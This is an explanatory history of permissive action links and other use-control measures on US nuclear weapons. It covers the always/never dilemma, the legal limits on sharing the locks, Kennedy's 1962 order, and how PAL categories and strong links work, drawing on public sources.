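# Use-control locks on nuclear weapons, their sharing between rival states, and what this teaches about controls on AI

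## What use control of nuclear weapons means

States that own nuclear weapons need them to work whenever the national leadership orders their use, and never otherwise. Use control means the design features, codes and procedures that allow authorised use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay unauthorised use. Its best-known device is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock in or on the weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Between 1961 and 2007 the United States told the Soviet Union about its early locks, guided France, worked with Russia on related technology, and did not transfer such locks to China or Pakistan. The question of whether to help a rival control a dangerous technology now also arises with artificial intelligence, where states could share locks on AI chips and methods for making AI systems safe.

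### Always and never

The American military commands had to be able to strike a huge variety of Soviet targets at any hour of any day, and still never fire by mistake. Political scientists call this pair of demands the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan, quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, credits the phrase to Peter Feaver and thinks political leaders were asking the commands to do the impossible.

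The design of a warhead shows why the demands conflict. Designers enclose the parts that set off the explosion in a barrier, so that lightning or a power surge cannot reach them. A tighter barrier makes an accident less likely, but the firing signal is also electrical energy, and it has to come in from outside. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), an unofficial guide to the American arsenal, points out that a perfect barrier would therefore make the weapon impossible to detonate. Every real barrier has a gate in it, which may open when it should not or stay shut when the order comes.

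Engineers treat these failures separately. Reliability is the probability that a weapon performs as its designers and the military intended. Safety is about how parts fail, and it relies mostly on passive features that protect the weapon without anyone having to act. In the American requirement, "never" means that, before the enabling and arming signals arrive, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation is no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in a credible accident. The department sets no such figure for deliberate misuse, and it is hard to see what the figure would mean, because a person, unlike lightning, can try another combination when the first one fails.

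The dilemma also affects the choice of who may give the order. If only the President can, an enemy who kills the President or cuts communications may prevent any retaliation. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975) discusses a plan to delegate the authority in advance, in case a surprise attack disables the President and no lawful successor can be reached, and calls it "a logical and prudent precaution". General Earl Partridge, a former head of North American air defence, told the *New York Times* in 1958 that his command already held such a power, since an attack might arrive faster than news of the decision to retaliate. The researchers could not confirm his claim because the relevant orders are secret.

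Delegation of this kind strengthens "always" but weakens "never", because more people can start a nuclear exchange. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado argues that states that delegate launch authority to lower commanders early in a crisis run a greater risk of unintended escalation. With a coded lock, a commander can have a weapon ready to fire but cannot fire it until a code arrives. If the code does not get through, the commander cannot carry out a valid order to fire.

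### Accident, misuse and theft

Nuclear safety is protection against a detonation that nobody intends, such as one caused by a truck crashing and burning while carrying a warhead. It consists of components that keep the weapon inert through fire, shock and stray current.

Use control is meant to prevent unauthorized use by people who already have access to a nuclear weapon. An officer who lawfully holds a weapon may decide to fire it without orders, or an ally's forces may do so with one stationed on their soil. Fences do not stop these people, because they are already past the guards and know the equipment.

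Outsiders may also break into a store and steal a weapon. To prevent this, a state needs ordinary security: guards, fences, sensors and vetting for everyone who works near the weapons. American staff go through a background investigation, a medical evaluation and a personal interview before they start, and their superiors review them periodically afterwards.

These problems overlap. A thief who gets the weapon becomes its holder, and from then on the lock matters more than the fence. The U.S. Department of Defense's handbook lists unauthorised actions among the hazards that weapon-system safety must guard against, alongside accidents, errors and acts of nature. An older chapter of the department's rules, *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), calls use control and safety inseparable, because designers have to check every control feature against the safety requirements. Keeping the word "safety"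 for accidents is still useful, because a lock controls who can use the weapon and better fire protection does not.

In the 1996 chapter, the department defines use control as the active steps that "allow the authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use" of a nuclear weapon. It says that PALs delay a deliberate attempt to achieve a detonation, but does not promise that they defeat one. A lock that stops someone who has the weapon for an hour may not stop someone who has good tools and months to work. The delay gives others time to get the weapon back. American forces therefore have a standing duty to regain control immediately if they fail to keep intruders out.

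### Two people, and the place of the lock

Some use control works without a lock. The two-person rule, for example, requires at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or forbidden.

The same idea applies to firing. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson described the steps from decision to destruction in a passage that the Congressional Research Service reprints: "Two or more men must independently decide the order has been given", and they must then act independently. In the underground posts that control Minuteman missiles, America's land-based intercontinental missiles, two officers compare the code in a launch order with sealed codes from a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. Both officers then turn their launch keys at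 the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach. A crew in another post must do the same before the missiles will launch.

This stops one person from acting alone. It does not stop people who agree to act together, and it does not check the President, who has sole authority to order use. A coded lock solves part of this problem, because even a whole crew acting together lacks the code if higher command has kept it.

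The United States puts such locks in two places. In the 1996 chapter, a PAL is part of the warhead, and its code enables circuits that the weapon needs before it can arm. There are several categories of PAL. A coded switch system is on the missile or aircraft and blocks launch or release. The department calls these systems the Positive Enable System, which requires a code before an intercontinental missile can launch, and the Code Enable System, which is a similar control for bombs and for cruise missiles on strategic bombers and submarines. By 2020 the crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers all needed a code from outside, which they receive with the order once the President has authorised it. The department's use of the term PAL is not entirely consistent, since its 2020 definition also includes devices attached to the wider weapon system that block launching.

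The lock's location matters most when the warhead is separated from its carrier. If someone removes the warhead from a locked missile, the missile's lock no longer protects the warhead, but a PAL stays with it. However, a PAL connects to the arming circuits, so whoever installs one must know the warhead's internal design. A lock on the launcher requires much less of that knowledge, which probably makes it easier for one state to discuss with another.

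A state without locks can get part of their effect by keeping its weapons disassembled. The 1996 chapter also lists this among the American measures, with crews removing critical components and storing them separately until an emergency message authorises use. Separation is cheap and requires no foreign help, but crews need hours to assemble a weapon, and until they finish it does not meet the "always" requirement.

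### Four levels of sharing

The least a government can do to help another nuclear state improve its use control is to reveal that a control device exists. President Johnson did this publicly in 1964, when he spoke of "complex codes and electronic devices" that prevent unauthorised actions. The speech gave few details, but foreign weapons programmes could learn from it that the problem had a solution and that a rival thought the solution worth paying for.

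Explaining the principle of a permissive action link (PAL) goes further. Part of the path to arming the weapon stays disabled until the PAL receives the correct code, and the U.S. Department of Defense now publishes that much in its handbook. Foreign engineers who know this still have to build the lock, make it resist tampering, and fit it to their own warheads.

A government can also hand over the design. The U.S. Code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare* defines "design" as specifications, plans, drawings and blueprints, the information in them, and the research and development data that bear on that information. With the design, a recipient can copy the lock and study how to defeat the donor's own. The line between sharing principles and sharing a design is unclear, because an engineer who answers enough questions about why one approach failed and another worked has passed on research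 data without handing over any drawings.

A state that receives the hardware does not have to make it, but it has to fit foreign parts inside its warheads and trust that they do only what the supplier claims. The supplier learns something about the warheads but can no longer keep track of its own components.

### What the law restricts

Two legal texts limit how far an American government can go along this scale. One is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which sets up a class of secrets called Restricted Data. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, the class covers all data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. The word "utilization" extends the class beyond weapon design. The Act does not count a separable missile or aircraft as part of the atomic weapon, so a lock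 on the launcher may fall outside weapon design, but information on how that lock governs the weapon's use could still be Restricted Data.

Section 141 of the Act, which the U.S. Code prints under *Policy of Commission*, forbids any exchange of Restricted Data with other nations except as section 144 authorises. Section 144, in its turn, allows some sharing with allies for war planning, training and compatible delivery systems. For the exchange of data about the weapons themselves the conditions in the U.S. Code are strict:

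- The other nation has already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".
- It contributes substantially to mutual defence with the United States under an international arrangement.
- It needs the data to improve its ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons.
- The President finds that the exchange will promote American defence and security without unreasonable risk.

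Congress added these terms in 1958. They suit an ally that has its own bomb, and no rival can meet them. They are also odd for anyone who wants to share locks, because the test is whether the data improve the recipient's capacity to build weapons, with no mention of making weapons harder to misuse. Section 91c, a related provision on hardware reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, lets the President authorise the transfer of non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons, again only to a nation that has made substantial progress.

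For decades, if a fact about a lock was Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act allowed the government to tell a rival only by declassifying the fact, which meant telling everyone. Under a change Congress made in October 1994, the Energy Department may share Restricted Data with another nation, even one that is not an ally, for purposes including treaty verification and the "control of and accounting for atomic weapons". The two governments need a formal agreement, and the President must find that the cooperation serves the security of both countries and carries no unreasonable risk for either. The wording does not settle whether "control" includes coded locks or only custody and counting.

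The other text is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. In Article I, each nuclear-weapon state that joins the treaty promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This covers allies and rivals, whether or not they have nuclear weapons. Each nuclear-weapon state also promises not to "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or otherwise acquire such weapons, or control over them.

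On a plain reading, the ban on transferring nuclear weapons in Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cover locks, because a lock is not a weapon. The article's ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. Article I therefore leaves the United States free to help another nuclear-weapon state put locks on its weapons, and the limits on such help have to come from American law and policy.

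Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia has taken), the United Kingdom, France and China. Pakistan first tested in 1998, so it remains a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty however many warheads it builds. This is why there is a legal dispute over whether supplying American locks for those warheads would be forbidden assistance.

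## The decision to lock American weapons in Europe, and its slow execution

In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the American nuclear programme, toured the European bases where the United States kept nuclear weapons for its NATO allies. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, advised them. Accounts of the trip are vague on details but consistent about the main scene. Allied aircraft carrying American nuclear weapons stood on runways in West Germany and Turkey, with their allied pilots in the cockpits, ready to take off at the first warning. The weapons were fully operational, and the only sign of American control was a sentry of about eighteen with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly started to take off, he said he would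 shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

### Why allied custody came first

The Atomic Energy Act required the United States to keep possession of these weapons. Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, doubted that it was doing so. In a closed meeting in September 1962, he told General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe, that American control had become "just a token custody" (*Executive Session*, 1962). He pointed out that the Act refers to "transfer" and "possession" but never to "custody", the word officials used for the arrangement. He thought one could still argue that no transfer had taken place if Americans held the warhead and an ally held only the missile, but that the case was different once the weapon was on an allied aircraft waiting to take off. Most of Congress believed that the executive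 was obeying the law, and Holifield did not want his committee to go along with a fiction.

Kennedy had similar doubts. According to the National Security Archive, a research library of declassified documents at George Washington University, he wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". General Maxwell Taylor set out the limits in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*. The executive branch accepted that a President could not transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or an agreement approved by both houses of Congress. But he could make weapons available to an American commander while withholding the decision to use them. A coded lock offered a physical way to withhold that decision, even when the weapon was already mounted on an allied aircraft.

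Holifield also worried about who might govern the host countries. He told Lemnitzer that an unstable government, or one that included communists, created an unnecessary risk of espionage and sabotage. His example was France, where gunmen had just hit President de Gaulle's car with bullets. On the 1960 tour, Agnew had suggested putting an electronic device in each weapon, with Americans holding the master control, in case someone seized the weapons or colonels staged a revolt. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built American warheads, was also on the tour, and the commission's laboratories soon started work on the device.

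Some American officers also caused alarm, including General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, the American force of long-range bombers and missiles, and seemed unstable to his own colleagues. But Steven Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has collected the public record on PALs, argues in *The secret code is 00000000* that the first locks were meant to keep control of weapons that were physically in allied hands or that an invading army might capture, and had nothing to do with such men. He thinks Kennedy could never have persuaded Congress to accept the locks as a check on American generals.

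He overstates this a little, because officials did list misuse by American troops among the dangers, but the order of priority seems right. General Partridge, the former air-defence chief, led a task force that examined the controls in Europe during the Berlin crisis. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), the task force found the safeguards on American-held weapons adequate and recommended new steps to prevent seizure of weapons assigned to other NATO forces. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, told Kennedy that even this group had not concentrated on the security of the weapons, and he wanted the Defense Department to investigate further. Kennedy had already issued one order on unauthorised use in NATO Europe, which the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* dates to 6 April 1961.

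### What Wiesner thought the locks could do

In the spring of 1962 Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, how fast the government could put locks on the weapons overseas and what this would cost. Wiesner replied on 29 May. His memorandum is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), the order that Kennedy issued eight days later. It starts from the question of what a "permissive link", as officials then called the lock, is supposed to achieve. Wiesner listed four objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

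1. Stop a single mentally disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seizes it by force.

He did not try to design a programme around any of these, but asked how much the best equipment then available would help. Existing measures gave some protection against a disturbed individual, and he expected the locks to make that protection "probably decisive". He was also confident that the locks would deter troops from using their weapons without orders, though he did not claim they would stop a determined unit with enough time. He thought the available locks were not enough to protect a weapon in the hands of a foreign power. Full protection would require a weapon that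 destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had yet developed one.

Wiesner left out the legal and political requirements as beyond the scope of his review. The omission is curious, since legal possession was the committee's original concern. It may simply have been a question for lawyers, because an engineer's judgment that a lock would hold could not settle whether a locked American bomb under a German aircraft was still in American possession.

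The Atomic Energy Commission proposed fitting bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles with an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number to open. On bombs that could not easily take this lock, technicians would put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the bomb needed in order to arm. The arming plugs for those bombs, for nuclear artillery shells, and for short-range missiles such as the Honest John would stay in safes that could destroy their contents. The commission had no equipment to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon that troops might carry close to the front.

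Any level of command could hold the combinations to the locks. Taylor pointed out that the designers needed to know which level would hold them, which weapons to protect, and how long they had to produce the devices. Wiesner left the level of command open, and twice told the President that the American custodian in the field could hold the combination if circumstances required. The weapon would then be as ready as before. This made the proposal much easier for the military to accept, but it also meant that a government could install the locks with almost no change in who controlled the weapons.

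### Five options and one order

Wiesner asked the Atomic Energy Commission to estimate the cost of five programmes, ranging from the most urgent weapons to all those in the European theatre. The surviving copies of the White House memorandum are hard to read in places, but the figures below are consistent with both machine-read versions.

| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Completion | Total cost | Spending in fiscal 1963 |
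|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Warheads for the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to non-American NATO forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
| III | The same, with those for the British systems included | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
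| IV | All weapons in option III, plus American forces' weapons for NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
| V | All weapons in option IV, plus those on American systems in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

In the table, locking every weapon assigned to the allies, including Britain, would cost $10.2 million. Adding the weapons of America's own forces would more than double the cost and take another eight months. Wiesner did not recommend any of the options. He wrote that all of them were technically possible at relatively small cost, so the President could choose on policy grounds alone.

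On 6 June Kennedy chose the fifth. His order committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons that NATO commands held or were due to receive, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". It did not cover the bombers and intercontinental missiles based in the United States. He told the Secretary of Defense to draw up an installation schedule and to consult the State Department about the political problems of having some weapons in American units and others assigned to allies. The Atomic Energy Commission was to begin urgent research on better locks, as Wiesner had advised. Wiesner also wanted designers to build an electronic lock into every future weapon, so that a later President would always have the option.

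The congressmen who had first pushed for locks thought Kennedy was going too far. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee had wanted locks where foreigners might get at a weapon, and that on American ships they would only cause obstruction or delay. He traced the wider order to the President's advisers, who believed that the United States had to treat all NATO forces alike. They had recently applied the same principle to two-stage (thermonuclear) weapons. After deciding not to assign these to allied alert aircraft, the government removed them from American alert units as well. Several committee members had written to Kennedy on 14 May to object to this reasoning.

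Neither Wiesner's memorandum nor Kennedy's order explains the choice to lock American weapons as well as allied ones, but it had a clear diplomatic advantage. The allies would almost certainly have seen locks on their weapons alone as a sign of distrust, whereas Washington could present locks on both as good practice for everyone.

### What the commanders feared, and what they gained

Officers' simplest objection was that a lock might break and leave them with a weapon they could not use. Wiesner admitted that the first devices were of "development quality", and the government planned to install them in a hurry. But the devices were simple, and he reported general agreement that they would not make the weapons inherently less reliable.

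A harder problem was that the code might not arrive. Lemnitzer expected communications to be tenuous in a nuclear war. He told the committee that he did not want American troops to find their nuclear weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. He warned that if the government rushed a device into service, American forces could be "disarmed in effect". Holifield had some sympathy. At one base, the visitors had found that the unit depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander in Paris. Lemnitzer answered that a better network would be mostly working by the end of the year.

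Wiesner had already given the best reply to this objection. A unit that needed an order before it could fire also needed a channel to receive it, and the same channel could carry the code. NATO's nuclear units had instructions not to fire, or even make final preparations, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. For an officer who obeyed those instructions, a lock added a code to a message he had to wait for anyway. It made a great difference only to an officer who expected to fire after losing contact, which the lock was meant to prevent. Wiesner's reply does not fully answer the objection, because separate codes for separate weapons mean more codes that can go astray, and he conceded that managing them could become very complex.

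Pride and autonomy also mattered. Senior generals neither liked nor trusted Kennedy, according to *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025). They thought him young, inexperienced and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted the American military. Bellovin thinks they misread it, since the order grew out of fears about host countries and overrun bases. Still, a general who accepted a lock lost some autonomy. He had been able to fire in an emergency and answer for it afterwards, but now he would have to ask a superior for the code first.

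The Pentagon came to support locks because they would let it disperse nuclear weapons more widely. NATO planned to use nuclear artillery shells, short-range missiles and portable nuclear mines against a Soviet armoured attack that its conventional forces probably could not stop. According to Bellovin's 2004 account, these weapons had to be with the forward units in West Germany, which were the most likely to be overrun in the first days. A desperate junior officer might also fire without permission. Without locks, a prudent government would keep the weapons in a few depots well behind the front until war seemed close, but an enemy could then destroy or capture many at once. With locks, a commander could disperse the weapons early while higher authority kept the final decision to use them.

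According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had stopped sending further weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were being prepared. Commanders who wanted more weapons near the front therefore had a reason to want the locks too.

Congress remained wary of loosening other restrictions. The November 1965 press report *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads* describes allied aircraft that still waited near the end of the runway with American warheads aboard, without permission to take off on patrol. Three years earlier, the Defense Department had moved to let British and Belgian pilots fly with nuclear air-to-air missiles, but the Joint Committee blocked the plan at the last minute.

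### A programme that took decades

The government cannot have finished installing the locks in September 1962, the date some accounts give along with a cost of $23 million. When Holifield met Lemnitzer on 18 September, the administration was still asking Congress for the $23.3 million it needed, and even the smallest of Wiesner's programmes would have taken until June 1963. The mistake probably comes from the funding request, which matches both the month and the sum.

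Later documents confirm that the work went on for years. On 22 March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority among government projects, which suggests that it was unfinished. In July 1964, Bundy received a schedule of the locks required in 1964, 1965 and 1966, enclosed with the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964). Wiesner's table gave August 1964 as the estimated completion date for the programme Kennedy chose, but the work seems to have run well past it.

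A few locks may have reached Europe by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had none. Turkish forces controlled the missiles and Americans controlled the warheads. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the President's explicit permission.

The danger that the congressmen had described nearly came about in 1974, when two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, clashed. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger discovered that many American tactical weapons still had no PAL, and that some military commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of the weapons on their soil. Twelve years had passed since Kennedy's order, and it took about two more to put some kind of lock on all the tactical weapons.

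Even then, the locks were often simple mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap for bombs that could not take anything better. In 1981 they still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe, and some remained in use in 1987. They probably lasted so long because the better locks were part of the warhead's electronics, so an upgrade often had to wait until the weapon was replaced or underwent a major rebuild. Military reluctance may also have slowed the work, but it is hard to tell by how much.

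Kennedy's choice had included bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters, but naval weapons at sea generally did without PALs. The Navy's reasons were reasonable. An enemy was unlikely to capture a weapon from a warship, no foreign troops held any part of it, and a code might be slow to reach a submerged submarine. To launch a submarine's missiles, the officers needed several different keys and the cooperation of most of the crew. Some weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, had PALs that the Navy activated only when it brought the weapons ashore. Missile launches from submarines had no coded control until the second half of the 1990s, when the Navy added one that resembles a coded switch system.

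### The eight zeros

Kennedy's order also left out the land-based Minuteman missile. In August 1963 officials postponed a decision on a lock for it until they had a feasibility study, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The missiles later got a coded control, which became the subject of the best-known story about nuclear locks.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, said in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros because it feared that the real numbers might not be available in an emergency. By his account, the launch checklist told crews to confirm that the dials stood at zero, and this went on until 1977. The Air Force later denied his account, telling the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The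 denial, which became public in 2014, covers only the use of the code to enable a missile. Crews could have kept the dials at zero for years without ever enabling a missile for war, so both statements, read literally, could be true.

Bellovin objects that Blair misidentified the lock. Blair called it a PAL, but the code belonged to a coded switch system, which controlled the launch of the missile. If Blair is right about the zeros, they removed a barrier to an unauthorised launch by the crew, but his story is not evidence that the PALs in Europe had trivial codes.

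Bellovin tends to believe Blair about the zeros, because the Pentagon was so anxious about any malfunction that could block a valid launch. He adds in his 2025 account that the coded switch on the missiles was meant to restrain the launch officers, since their seniors had the numbers anyway. The older safeguard was a pair of keys set too far apart for one person to turn both. From what Bellovin has read, launch officers everywhere worked out that one man could fasten a spoon to one key and pull it with a string while he turned the other. He says that the command began to use real numbers only after Blair had taken the matter to Congress.

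### Britain's own weapons

Wiesner's table lists Britain separately in two places because he treated the American weapons based there as a distinct policy question. Kennedy included them in his decision to install locks. Britain decided against coded locks for the weapons it built itself and relied on discipline and procedure instead. The Royal Air Force's last nuclear bomb, the WE.177, needed only a simple key to arm it and stayed in service until 1998. British submarine crews can fire their missiles without a code from ashore, although several crew members have to act together.

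The main American reasons for the first locks hardly applied to Britain. It did not leave its bombs on foreign aircraft with a single British sentry to guard them, and few people in London expected a revolt by colonels. British submarines also had to be able to retaliate after an attack had destroyed the government, when there might be nobody left to send a code. In the 1960s, naval leaders also resisted locks because they thought it wrong to suggest that senior officers might defy orders.

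## How the locks and safety devices in a warhead work

The permissive action link (PAL) that Kennedy ordered for NATO's weapons in 1962 grew out of a safety device (Stevens, 2001, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*). Stevens was an engineer for three decades at Sandia, which designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers began to fit warheads with environmental sensing devices (ESDs), which allow arming only after the weapon has sensed the conditions of its intended flight. ESDs were no use in demolition munitions, nuclear charges that soldiers put in place by hand, because these never fly. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented an electromechanical switch that could protect them against accidents instead. It sat inside the weapon's case and closed only when it received a particular series of electrical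 pulses from outside, which the weapon would not meet by chance.

At first the pulses were not meant to be secret. In 1960, two of Wilkes's colleagues described Sandia's work on safety components to Harold Agnew at a routine briefing. After his tour of the NATO bases that December, Agnew connected the switch with the congressmen's worry about custody. If only a higher command knew the pulses, the people holding the weapon could not close the switch. The device was called a prescribed action link until the military services insisted on replacing "prescribed" with "permissive". Stevens links their insistence to the arguments at the time between civilians and officers over control of the weapons.

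A lock, like a safety switch, is a switch in the warhead's arming circuits that normally stays open so that no current can pass. A safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, whereas a lock should close soon after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. Sandia therefore used separate hardware for the two and had separate departments work on them.

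### From the order to the detonation

Suppose a NATO fighter is to drop a modern American bomb. Details vary between weapons, but the barriers come in roughly the same sequence. When a valid order arrives, someone enters the PAL code, either on the ground with portable equipment or from the cockpit, and the PAL completes its part of the arming circuit. The PAL guards against people who have the bomb but no authority to use it. Once the bomb is unlocked, the PAL does little to protect against accidents, such as the aircraft crashing.

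Some aircraft have a further lock. The crew of the B-1 bomber, for example, could not operate the PALs from the cockpit, so ground staff had to unlock the bombs before take-off. The crew then needed another code, for a coded switch system, to release them. This account comes from *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), an MIT student paper that relies largely on secondary sources.

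The next barrier is a strong link, a switch that stays open unless it receives a specific pattern of long and short electrical pulses. The operator sends this pattern, called the "unique signal", to show that a person means to arm the weapon. Engineers call this switch the intent strong link. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the weapon must not store the signal, so a person has to supply it. The switch guards against stray electricity that happens to act like an arming command.

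In 1962, for example, four Mark 28 bombs came off an alert aircraft at an overseas base with their high-voltage safety switches in the armed position. Stevens recalls that an investigator took seven months to find the cause. A loose nut in a junction box on the aircraft had connected an obsolete radar-heating circuit to an arming line. Ordinary current had evidently been enough to move the switches, but a loose nut is very unlikely to produce a complicated pattern of pulses.

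After the crew releases the bomb, ESDs measure its flight, many of them with accelerometers. The Genie, an early nuclear air-to-air missile, had to speed up and then slow down before it could arm, and many bombs could not arm below a set altitude. In a modern weapon, if the readings match the intended flight, a generator inside the weapon produces another unique signal, which closes the trajectory strong link. This helps prevent a detonation if someone arms the weapon, by mistake or on purpose, while it is still on the aircraft or in storage. It does not protect against a mistaken launch, because the weapon then flies as its designers intended.

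A sensor may also not be able to distinguish some accidental falls from a deliberate drop. In January 1961, a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs separated from it. One came down on its parachute with little damage. Elliott explains that the trajectory signal has to pass through the intent strong link, so even a fall that looks deliberate has no effect until the operator has sent the intent signal.

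When both strong links have closed, electrical energy can reach the firing set, the unit that sets off the detonators. The battery's voltage is too low to set them off directly, so the weapon has to convert it first. In October 1961 the weapons laboratories adopted the safety principle that a weapon should store its energy in a form that cannot fire it. A short circuit at the battery therefore cannot by itself cause a detonation.

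It is sometimes hard to close the lock early and the safety switches late. One version of the B61 bomb stood on alert in Europe under old F-4 fighters, which had no equipment for sending the intent signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be as late as was practical. The Air Force preferred to disable the intent strong link when crews loaded the bombs. The bombs then stood on alert without one of their two main protections against an accidental detonation.

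### From combination locks to Category F

The oldest locks were mechanical, and the user dialled the combination on the weapon itself. The electromechanical and electronic locks that followed fall into categories A to F, though the usual lists omit E. Much of the detail is still secret, and published accounts differ on several points in the table.

| Lock | Code length | Where the user enters the code | Limit on tries | Other functions |
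|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits, depending on the account | On the weapon | None | None |
| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | On the ground, with a portable device connected to the weapon | None | None |
| Category B | 4 digits in most accounts, up to 6 in Elliott | On the ground or in the cockpit | In later versions at least | Relocking and changing the code |
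| Category C | 6 digits | Accounts do not specify | Yes | Possibly just a later version of B |
| Category D | 6 digits | On the ground or in the cockpit | Yes | Several valid codes, training codes, disablement |
| Category F | 12 digits | On the ground or in the cockpit | Yes | As in D |

Category A was the first PAL, and crews had to operate it on the ground before they committed the weapon to a target. Sandia's engineers carried about 25 pounds of demonstration equipment to Washington as hand luggage. In the field, the batteries and chargers proved unreliable, and two engineers went to Europe to help. Wiesner's assurance about reliability may have been true of the switch in the warhead, but crews also needed a working battery to unlock it. Stevens remembers extreme resentment among officers, some of whom thought that civilians had forced the locks on them and that the faulty equipment put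 their missions at risk.

With Category B, a bomber or fighter crew could unlock a bomb from the cockpit. The bomb could stay locked on the runway and for most of the flight, and the crew could still act on an order that came after take-off.

Category D locks let one weapon accept several codes. This eased Wiesner's worry about managing a separate code for every weapon. A single shared code would be simpler, but releasing one weapon would then reveal the code for all of them. With several codes in each lock, weapons can belong to different groups, and one short message can unlock only a chosen group. A training code makes the lock behave in an exercise as though it had opened, without arming anything.

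Elliott writes that PALs became notably more powerful only in the 1980s, with Categories D and F. That date is probably too late for Category D, which engineers first designed for the warhead of the Lance, a short-range missile that the Army introduced in the 1970s. In his list of the American stockpile around 2005, the B61 bombs for fighter aircraft have Category F locks and the bombs for the B-2 have Category D locks. Category F, the newest, was therefore on the type of bomb that the United States keeps in Europe.

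A limit on tries matters as much as the length of the code. Without a limit, a short code only costs a thief time. Suppose that a lock permits ten tries, an illustrative number, and that the thief guesses ten different codes at random. The chance of success is the number of tries divided by the number of possible codes:

- A 4-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so the chance is 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000.
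- A 6-digit code has a million possibilities, so the chance is 1 in 100,000.
- A 12-digit code has a trillion possibilities, so the chance is 1 in 100 billion.

If a 6-digit lock accepts any of six codes, each guess is six times as likely to work, and the chance of opening the lock within the allowed tries rises to about 1 in 17,000. The calculation also assumes that the holders of the code chose it at random and kept it secret. A longer code gives no extra protection against someone who has seen it. An exhausted crew that keeps making mistakes may also reach the limit on tries and lock itself out of a weapon it has orders to use.

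### Building the lock into the weapon

The first locks were switches attached to the arming circuit, and Wiesner had not expected them to protect a weapon held by a foreign power. In his order, Kennedy therefore asked the laboratories for mechanisms that would make a weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

The laboratories had been arguing about this for some time. Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of warheads, was working on a highly tamper-resistant system. When the laboratories drafted their joint statement on safety in 1961, Stevens had to tone down Livermore's passage on tamper resistance. Livermore's representative replied that he had already toned it down as far as he would, and that his laboratory would withdraw its endorsement if the passage were weakened further. The final statement kept one mild sentence, which recommended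 that the laboratories investigate ways to make weapons more tamper-resistant. In mid-1963 the Atomic Energy Commission moved the work to Sandia.

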